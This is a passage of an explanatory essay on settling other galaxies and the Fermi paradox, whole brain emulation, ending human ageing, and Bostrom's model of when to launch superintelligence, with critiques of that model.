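minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ potential lives. With ten billion biological people around each star instead, the number alive at once would be 10²³.

The figure of 10⁴² is within physical limits, since Forethought estimates that computers running near the Landauer limit could perform about 10⁴⁶ operations a second on the Sun's power. Bostrom also counts only a tiny part of the affectable universe, which Ord estimates contains at least 10²¹ stars. But the larger total depends on whether computers can run human minds.

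Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should care more about safety than speed. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's figures support this, because we would have to delay about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies. The argument also assumes that failing to create a happy life is a loss, which many philosophers deny.

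### Why nobody seems to have come

If people could settle other galaxies, aliens could have done it long ago. The conflict between this expectation and the apparently empty sky is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. People usually discuss it only for the Milky Way, but Armstrong and Sandberg point out that intergalactic travel makes the puzzle much larger. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from 2.6 million galaxies. If they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the number rises to 388 million.

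Only one group in one of those galaxies would need to want to come here. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest motives such as curiosity, escape from a powerful government, and insurance against disaster. A government might also send "police probes" everywhere first, to stop dissidents from escaping or rivals from seizing resources. These motives are plausible for humans and possibly for anything that evolved by competition, though nobody can test how common they are.

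Astronomers have looked for galaxies that a civilisation has filled with Dyson swarms. Such a galaxy, like a single star with a swarm, would be dimmer than expected in visible light and brighter than expected in the infrared. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University reported a search of about 100,000 galaxies with the WISE space telescope. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 in which the share could be above half. Intense star formation behind dust explains at least some of the 50. Dust often causes false alarms in these searches, as it did for the single stars that Zackrisson and colleagues observed.

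Astronomers can also look for missing light. A disc galaxy's rotation speed predicts its brightness, so one full of swarms would look dimmer than predicted. In 2015, Zackrisson's group tested 1,359 disc galaxies this way and found no strong candidates. They set a tentative upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the share of such galaxies that a civilisation has transformed.

Finding none in 100,000 galaxies implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one nearby galaxy in 33,000 has a civilisation using nearly all of its starlight. The result doesn't exclude settlers who use less. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy, so a patient civilisation might lose little energy by not collecting starlight. Settlers might also hide on purpose, or save their resources until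 the universe is colder, as the aestivation hypothesis proposes.

### Perhaps civilisations are very rare

People who expect other civilisations to exist usually rely on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that it is a mistake to use a single best guess for each factor.

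They illustrate this with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average for each is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. If that rate were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer repeatedly draws all nine factors at random, about 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average remains 100 because a few galaxies contain very many civilisations.

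The real factors are far more uncertain, especially the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Using ranges based on current science, and accounting for the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the probability that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. These ranges depend heavily on judgements about how life began, but it remains true that the average number of civilisations can be high even when the most likely outcome is that we are alone.

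The rarity of civilisations does not affect whether settlement is feasible, but it makes the absence of visible settlement weaker evidence against feasibility. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent probability that settlement is feasible, and assumes that any civilisation able to do it would do so visibly. If there is a 40 per cent chance that no such civilisation arose near enough for us to notice, seeing no sign of settlement should lower the probability of feasibility from 50 to 29 per cent. If that chance is only 1 per cent, the probability of feasibility should fall to 1 per cent.

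Civilisations might instead be common but destroy themselves before launching any probes. Settlement could still be feasible in that case, but our own chances would look worse. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that this happens, because a civilisation might launch probes only a few decades after acquiring dangerous technology, and almost every civilisation would have to destroy itself in that time.

### Perhaps the settlers are on their way

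Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and prevent new ones from arising where they settle, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Their argument starts from how early humanity seems to have appeared. If life must pass through *n* unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all rises with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation. Many small stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should arise far in the future, unless others have filled the universe by then.

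We might not see them because fast settlers follow closely behind their own light. Ignoring the expansion of space, the time between the first sight of a civilisation that starts at distance *d* and its arrival is

(*d*/*c*) × (1/*f* − 1)

where *f* is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. From a billion light years away, settlers at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before they arrived, but at 90 per cent for only 110 million.

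Olson (2015) modelled this effect in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, choosing how often civilisations arise so that humanity's arrival date is average. In one version of the model, the expected number of expanding civilisations visible from Earth is 35 if they travel at a tenth of the speed of light, 0.24 at half, and 0.013 at nine tenths. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence against common, slow, visible settlers, but almost no evidence against fast ones.

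Hanson's explanation requires fast intergalactic settlement to be feasible. If he is right, humanity's share would be smaller. He and his colleagues estimate that each civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. Humanity would also lose more galaxies by waiting, since others would claim nearby ones first. The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that intelligent life required a series of unlikely steps. Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may have been no such steps, and that intelligent life appeared when it did because the Earth's environment had only recently become suitable.

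### Perhaps technology levels off

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), the astronomer Robin Corbet prefers an explanation he calls mundane. He supposes that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations and that their technology stops improving somewhat above our level. In his account, either none can build a Dyson sphere or none has a use for one.

Corbet cites signs that progress is slowing, including the weakening of Moore's law and a study that found papers and patents becoming less disruptive. He adds that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, so a stable population might never want a star's whole output. He also sees no obvious way to turn a discovery about dark matter into new technology. These points are weak evidence for a permanent ceiling. World energy use has kept rising, and a slowdown over a few decades is a poor guide to the next million years.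 A Dyson swarm or a slow probe also doesn't obviously require new physics.

Corbet accepts that slow interstellar probes may be possible, so he proposes a second reason for their absence: civilisations lose interest after meeting enough others like themselves, and still fear that their self-copying machines might turn on them. In his example, the galaxy has 100,000 civilisations and each stops after meeting 100 others. Probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light would find that many in about 1.85 million years, within 1,800 light years of home. A typical civilisation would explore only 0.1 per cent of the galaxy.

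Both numbers are guesses, as Corbet acknowledges. He also recognises that the argument may be weakest in requiring every civilisation to stop. If each of the 100,000 has an independent chance *q* of carrying on, the chance that all of them stop is (1 − *q*)^100,000, which is at least one half only if *q* is below about 1 in 144,000. A physical limit would restrain every civilisation, whereas boredom and fear would have to stop them almost without exception.

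Of the explanations considered here, only a ceiling on technology counts directly against settling other galaxies. A spacecraft at the speed in Corbet's example could not reach them, because escaping the Milky Way from the Earth's position takes about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light. Boredom and fear do not affect whether settlement is feasible, and a civilisation that found itself alone would have less reason to be bored. Corbet says that one confirmed Dyson sphere or alien probe would refute his hypothesis.

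## Human minds run on computers

Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ minds in the Virgo Supercluster depends on computers being able to run human minds. The most direct way to do this would be uploading, or whole brain emulation, which turns a scan of a particular brain into a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out the standard plan. It distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same results as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal steps, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a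 childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

### Scan, interpret, simulate

The scan would destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images must resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal each other) and estimate how each part behaves. A computer would run the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

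Sandberg and Bostrom argue that to emulate a brain, modellers would need to know what its parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to its neighbours, but not how the brain produces thought. This works only if the brain has some level below which a simple summary can replace the finer details without changing what happens above it. Digital computers have such a level, so a program can emulate an old games console by keeping track of its bits and ignoring its electric currents. Turbulent fluids have none, because small eddies alter large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain is like a turbulent fluid in this respect.

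The level of detail also determines how much computing power the emulation needs. The roadmap estimates this by multiplying the number of parts by the operations needed to update each part and by the number of updates per second. It then projects when $1 million would buy that much power, assuming that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years (the early date) or 6.4 years (the late date).

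| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| Each neuron's firing | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and currents within neurons | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044–2087 |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048–2093 |
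| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

The second row should read 10¹⁹ operations a second, not 10¹⁸, because a quadrillion connections are each updated 1,000 times a second at 10 operations per update.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected the right level of detail to lie between the second and fourth rows, a ten-million-fold range in computing power. With current chips, running a mind would take about 100 kilowatts at the second row's level and about a terawatt at the fourth's, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. A living brain uses about 20 watts. The level matters just as much for estimates of the far future. Bostrom assumed that each mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second. If it needs 10²², the number of possible minds falls from his 10³⁸ to 10³³. If every molecule must be simulated, a single mind would need all the computers that ten stars could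 power.

### From worms to mice

No one has yet made a faithful emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. It was the first for any animal, and they had spent about 15 years tracing neurons by hand through slices of several worms. Researchers have since produced about ten more worm connectomes. The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but its modellers had to infer many electrical properties from other species because researchers had measured only a few in the worm itself. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag movement.

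In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. When another team first imaged this brain in 2018, tracing took about 11 hours of human work per neuron. FlyWire used AI to trace the neurons and people to correct the mistakes. The corrections took 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. In 2025 another group released a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons.

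Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map in 2024 to run a model of the whole brain with more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals as a voltage that leaks away over time, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

*w* = *W* × *s* × *n*

where *n* is the number of synapses between them, *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is a constant for the whole brain. *W* was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

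Shiu's team then compared 164 of the model's predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming the antennae, with experiments on real flies and found that 91 per cent were correct. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report this figure. It is hard to judge without knowing how well a simpler rule would have done, but it is good evidence that wiring alone determines much of what short, reflex-like circuits do.

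The fly model's neurons were silent until someone stimulated them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also lacked a body, learning, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and most of the slower effects of chemicals such as dopamine. It wasn't designed to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest standard for a working brain emulation, which is to produce a good range of the brain's basic activity, such as sleeping and waking states.

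For mammals, researchers have mapped only small samples of brain tissue. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, containing some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse. Software did most of the tracing, and by January 2025 people had checked just over 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals. A similar volume of human cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery, contained about 16,000 cells. The first release included 104 cells that people had fully checked.

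Recording activity in a living brain is harder than mapping the structure of a dead one. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. Researchers have come closest in young zebrafish, whose brains are transparent. There they can record about 80 per cent of the neurons, but only about once a second, which is too slow to separate individual signals. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or just over 1 per cent. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Anyone emulating a mouse or human brain will therefore have to infer how most of it behaves from its structure.

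### The step from fly to human

Recent zebrafish projects have cost roughly $100 per neuron mapped, compared with about $16,500 for the first worm. The costs in the table assume $100 per neuron for every animal, and the data sizes are for raw images at a resolution of 10 nanometres.

| Animal | Neurons | Image data (terabytes) | Mapping cost at $100 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 4–12 | $30,000 |
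| Fly | 140,000 | 80 | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion | $8.6 trillion |

A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and mapping it would produce about 12,500 times as much data. A human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. The cost estimates for mice and humans are probably too low for present methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours checking each neuron in the human sample, and at that rate checking a whole human brain would take about 150 million person-years.

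Mapping a human brain for $10 billion would require cutting the cost to about 12 cents per neuron, roughly 860 times less than now. The cost fell 165-fold in about 40 years after the first worm map. At that average pace, the remaining fall would take about 50 more years. It could come much sooner, because the newest tracing software makes about a tenth as many errors as earlier programs on some key measures.

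Computing power is a smaller obstacle if fairly simple model neurons are good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each one needs 300,000 to 4 million operations a second. For 86 billion neurons, the total is between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which the largest supercomputers already exceed. Memory and the speed of communication between chips are now the tighter limits. The roadmap's slower projection has also held up well so far. It implied that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by about 2023, and the American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022 at a cost of about $600 million.

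A superintelligence might trace neurons and fit models far faster than people do, though it would still need machines to slice and photograph the tissue.

### What a wiring map leaves out

An electron microscope shows a neuron's shape and contacts but very little of its chemistry. The images don't show which receptors a synapse has or which channels carry current through the cell's membrane, so modellers have to guess how strongly and how fast each part responds. The images also don't show the rules by which synapses change with use. An emulation without those rules might keep its old memories but couldn't form lasting new ones.

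Experiments on the worm confirm that predicting a brain's activity from its wiring is a serious problem. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are only one type of signalling molecule.

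Supporters of emulation reply that researchers can learn how structure determines behaviour in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply the results to larger ones. One team has recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish for two hours and is now working on the same fish's connectome. Expansion microscopy provides some of the missing chemical information. It swells the tissue with a gel until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and researchers have used it to label more than 20 proteins in one sample.

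Targeted experiments could also measure how strongly neurons affect one another. The fly's brain has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, far too many to test, but only about 0.01 per cent of them share a synapse. Dean Pospisil and colleagues therefore propose testing only the connected pairs, which leaves about 2 million. This assumes that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, but the worm results cast doubt on that.

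This evidence makes it very unlikely that anyone could emulate a human from a present-day wiring map. But most of what the maps lack is physically present in the tissue, so better scans could in principle record it. The learning rules are harder to obtain, since researchers have to watch living synapses change.

### Whether the brain is computable

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no program could do everything a mathematician's mind can. Suppose a program captured all of a mathematician's sound reasoning. By Gödel's theorem, if the program is consistent, there is a true statement that it can't prove. Penrose claims that the mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the program has missed something. Most logicians reject this step. Gödel's proof shows only that the statement is true *if* the program is consistent, and no mathematician can be sure that all of their own reasoning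 is consistent.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff also propose a mechanism in which an unknown, non-computable kind of physics acts on quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warmth would destroy such states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff disputes Tegmark's assumptions, but no experiment has shown that neurons work this way.

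Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the mind is computable and suggest that attempts at emulation would test this. If careful models of small brains kept failing in ways that missing chemical details could not explain, Penrose's view that the mind is not computable would become more plausible. A mind that depended on delicate quantum states would be impossible to copy exactly, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow a perfect copy of an unknown state.

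### Experience and identity

An emulation could talk about its pains and pleasures just as the original person did and still feel nothing. The philosopher John Searle compared a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. The comparison doesn't settle whether an emulation would feel anything, because a simulated calculator really does add. The dispute is over whether experience is like wetness, which requires particular materials, or like addition, which any suitable machine can do.

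The philosopher David Chalmers argues that experience is more like addition. He imagines a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded during the process, the person would sincerely report seeing vivid colours while seeing almost nothing. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own mind, and concludes that the person's experience would stay the same. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware, hold instead that an ordinary computer running a perfect model of a brain would have almost no experience. Both sides expect the emulation to behave in the same way, so testing its behaviour can't settle the disagreement.

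A conscious emulation might still not be the same person as the human who was scanned. If the scan left the brain unharmed, the original would wake up next to a copy with the same memories, and they couldn't both be the person who went to sleep. Destroying the original would leave only the copy, but it is hard to see how that could turn the copy into the original. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued from similar cases that identity isn't what matters in survival, and that it is enough if someone's memories, character and intentions continue in the right way. People who agree with him could regard uploading as survival, while others would regard it as dying and leaving a replacement. This disagreement would strongly affect who volunteered to be uploaded, but not what the emulations could do.

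### Copying, speed and backup

Emulations would be much easier to reproduce than people. At $15 a terabyte, storing the roadmap's model of individual neurons would cost about $120,000, though a model that included small molecules would cost $15 million. Once one person had trained as a surgeon, a thousand copies could work as surgeons. The copies would start with the same memories and gradually become less alike. Robin Hanson has based a detailed economic forecast on such workers.

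A computer 1,000 times as powerful as the minimum needed to run an emulation in real time might run it 1,000 times faster, provided that its chips could exchange signals quickly enough. The emulation would experience a year in less than nine hours, and a one-second experiment in the outside world would seem to last about 17 minutes.

Emulated people could also keep backups, so someone who saved a copy every night would lose at most a day's memories in an accident. Sandberg and Bostrom mention "digital immortality" as a possible result if concerns about identity can be met. Easy copying would also be dangerous, because a thief could run a stolen copy without its consent for as long as the hardware lasted.

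### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, including brain emulations and conscious AI systems. They asked respondents to consider only digital minds whose capacity for welfare (how well or badly their lives can go) was at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

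| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| Created by 2030 | 20% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |

Respondents rated brain simulations as the type of system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems based on machine learning. The dates are therefore mainly forecasts about conscious AI and give little information about when anyone will upload a human. When asked to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system created by 2040, respondents gave a median forecast that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years.

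The group consisted of 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Only two worked in industry. Caviola and Saad recruited them largely through professional contacts and organisations already interested in the subject, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. AI researchers in a larger and more representative survey also gave a median date of 2050 for when AI with subjective experience becomes as likely as not. Recruitment alone is therefore less likely to explain the 2050 figure, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether a computer can feel anything.

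## Ending ageing

Someone who wanted to keep a biological body, instead of being uploaded, could live for many centuries only if that body stopped ageing. Statistically, ageing is the rise in the risk of death as people get older. In rich countries, a healthy young adult has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. From about the age of 30, that risk doubles roughly every eight years, reaching about 8 per cent a year at 85. Ending ageing would mean keeping the risk at the young adult's level for life, so that a 300-year-old would be no more likely to die in a given year than a 25-year-old. People would still die from accidents, violence and infections.

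If the yearly risk of death is a constant *m*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*mt*), and the average remaining life is 1/*m* years. With *m* at 0.0007, the average is about 1,400 years. Half of all people would die within 990 years, and a tenth within 150.

Curing diseases one at a time would achieve far less. The table shows the average age at death for people who reach 30 with a 0.07 per cent yearly risk of dying.

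| Change in the risk of death | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None (doubles every 8 years) | 79 |
| Half as high at every age | 87 |
| A tenth as high at every age | 106 |
| Doubles every 16 years | 114 |
| Stops rising | about 1,460 |

Halving the risk of death at every age adds only eight years of life, because the risk doubles every eight years. People could live for many centuries only if the risk stopped rising with age, or almost stopped.

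### How much danger 1,400 years could justify

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the figure of 1,400 years to ask how much danger people alive today should accept to get superintelligence. He assumes that it would produce treatments that end ageing, and that the average person now has 40 years left. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch raises average remaining life when

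(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day.

The limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing itself proved untreatable, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

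People could also wait while researchers made the system safer, though some would die in the meantime. In the paper's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the risk afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Suppose the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The model then recommends waiting about nine years and launching when the danger is 19 per cent. That is much lower than 97 per cent, but it is still nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

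The best moment also differs between people. With the same rate of safety progress, someone with ten years left should accept a 48 per cent risk, and someone with 60 years left only 13 per cent. Bostrom recognises this conflict between old and young. In his later models, he gives less weight to distant years and to each additional year of an already long life, which usually makes it better to wait longer. The best course in these models is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study.

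The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In "Astronomical Waste", he put safety far ahead of speed. The two papers point in opposite directions mainly because only "Astronomical Waste" counts future people.

### Objections to the calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also argues that the model leaves out what people want. He expects that most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that many care about generations not yet born. He doesn't accept the paper's disclaimers as an excuse, because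 Bostrom chose which question to study first.

The point about consent is strong, because a gain in average life expectancy doesn't give anyone the right to gamble with other people's lives. Häggström's guess about what people would accept is less well supported, since he cites no survey and someone with a fatal illness might answer differently from someone in good health.

Another critic pointed out that the same calculation would justify killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, yet it is better than the gamble in one respect, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people at random may differ morally from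 allowing a technology to go ahead. This is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that the calculation can't settle the decision without further moral premises.

The paper discusses life extension without superintelligence, although other readers complained that it neglects the subject. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to roughly as many deaths as waiting 9.5 years does now (five years at the full risk and 45 at a tenth of it). But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. The omission matters because even a partial success would change the best time to launch. If ordinary medicine raised average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the danger at which launching is best in the basic model would fall from 19 per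 cent to 8 per cent.

### Animals that hardly age

The strongest evidence that ageing can be avoided comes from animals whose risk of death barely rises with age. In 2018 Graham Ruby and colleagues analysed records of more than 3,000 naked mole-rats, burrowing rodents about the size of a mouse. After the animals matured, their risk of dying stayed at about 1 in 10,000 a day. Some have lived for more than 30 years, while mice rarely reach four.

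A constant risk of death can still be high. One in 10,000 a day is 3.6 per cent a year, about 50 times the risk for a young human adult. At that rate, the average life is 27 years. Few of the animals in the study reached the greatest ages, so a late rise in risk would be hard to detect. Later work found that chemical marks on the mole-rats' DNA change with age, as they do in other mammals.

Hydra, a freshwater relative of jellyfish, comes closer to Bostrom's assumption. In the laboratory, its risk of death stays constant and below 1 per cent a year because it continually replaces its cells from stem cells. People could not copy that method in full, because replacing the brain's neurons might destroy the memories stored in their connections. Tortoises and turtles are better models for a complex body, and a 2022 study of 52 species in zoos found slow or negligible ageing in about three quarters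 of them.

These animals show that no law of physics makes a living body grow more fragile with time. But each species evolved its defences over millions of years and develops them from the embryo onwards. A treatment for people would have to change an adult body that developed without them. No known mammal lives close to 1,400 years on average, and the oldest bowhead whales reach only a little over 200.

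### Treatments in animals

Researchers can already lengthen the lives of laboratory animals. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's group doubled the lifespan of the worm *C. elegans* by altering one gene. The gains in mice are smaller. In 2009 three American laboratories gave the drug rapamycin to 600-day-old mice, roughly equivalent to 60-year-old people. The age by which 90 per cent had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. In 2025 a German team combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib and extended the typical mouse's life by about 30 per cent.

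Results in monkeys are less clear. Two long American studies fed rhesus monkeys less than usual, and the monkeys lived longer in one study but not in the other. The studies fed their comparison groups different diets, which may explain the disagreement. A 30 per cent gain would add more than 20 years to a person's life, but nobody has shown that a treatment for mice has the same effect in people. No treatment has stopped the risk of death from rising with age in any mammal.

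### Resetting old cells

A more ambitious approach is to try to make old cells young again. Something like this happens naturally in embryos, since a baby begins life young though it grows from its parents' adult cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can turn an adult mouse cell into something like an embryonic stem cell. The process also resets many of the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. But a fully reprogrammed cell loses its identity as a skin or nerve cell, and in mice the process can cause tumours. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch on some of the genes for a limited time, hoping to reset the marks without erasing the cell's identity.

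Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first* that in 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the genes to regrow damaged optic nerves and restore vision in mice. A company-run study published in 2024 gave the same three genes to mice 124 weeks old, near the end of their lives. They typically lived another 18.5 weeks, compared with about nine for untreated mice. The treatment doubled their remaining life but lengthened their whole life by only about 7 per cent.

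Sinclair's company, Life Biosciences (2026), announced in June that it had treated the first person with partial reprogramming. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes one of the trial's injections, given as early as April to a man in his early seventies. The treatment, called ER-100, uses a virus to carry the three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can switch them off. Ledford reports that the company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, a disease that destroys these nerve cells, and later some with a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. Matt Kaeberlein, who runs a company in the same field, told her that the eye is a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to be fatal.

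Life Biosciences published the first results on 8 October 2026. Three people with glaucoma had each received one injection at the lowest dose and eight weeks of doxycycline. None had a serious adverse event by day 56, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the three improved on a standard test of how dim a light they could see at many points in their field of vision. In each of them, at least 28 per cent of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, enough to detect a light about 2.5 times dimmer.

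This is encouraging evidence about short-term safety, but very weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no untreated group, and patients know they have received the drug. People often do better on this test with practice, and scores at damaged points can vary by more than 4 decibels between visits. The announcement includes no measurement of whether the cells became younger. Kurir's *Milijarderi žele da pobede starenje, a ljudi već su deo eksperimenta*, a report in Serbian, cites independent experts who think the treatment may simply have helped surviving cells work better. The News International's *FDA clears first age-reversal gene therapy trial for vision loss* gives May 2027 as the expected end of the main data collection.

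Cells in a dish have shown larger changes. Fraza's *Вчені омолодили клітини 80-річної людини більш ніж на 60 років*, a report in Ukrainian, describes a study from the University of Bonn, also published in October 2026. The researchers used two genes to turn blood cells from an 80-year-old into neural stem cells. After about 50 days, an epigenetic clock, which estimates age from marks on DNA, put the cells' age about 60 years lower. The change occurred even when the researchers restricted cell division, so the growth of a few young-looking cells is unlikely to explain it.

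Sinclair believes that ageing comes largely from the loss of this chemical information, not from irreversible damage. If he is right, reprogramming might one day rejuvenate most of the body. But old bodies also contain mutated DNA, dead neurons and worn cartilage. Resetting the marks would not directly repair any of these, so ending ageing would probably need several kinds of treatment.

### What the death records show

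In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Life expectancy was still rising in most of these places, but more slowly than before. Olshansky and colleagues concluded that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, and that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

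The usual reply is that nobody in these records had received a treatment for ageing. The records therefore can't show whether one is possible. Olshansky and his colleagues allow for such a treatment in the condition they set, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The study is still good evidence that fighting one disease after another brings smaller and smaller gains, as the table above suggests.

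The same records do weaken Amodei's more optimistic extrapolation. He expects AI to make progress in biology about ten times faster and has suggested that the human lifespan might double to 150, partly because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. Much of that gain came from saving infants and children, and rich countries can't repeat it.

### Why the trials take so long

A trial of a treatment for ageing has to run until enough participants have died to show an effect. Detecting a 20 per cent fall in the risk of death with reasonable confidence takes about 630 deaths. About 1 per cent of healthy 60-year-olds die each year, so a trial with 10,000 of them would last about six years.

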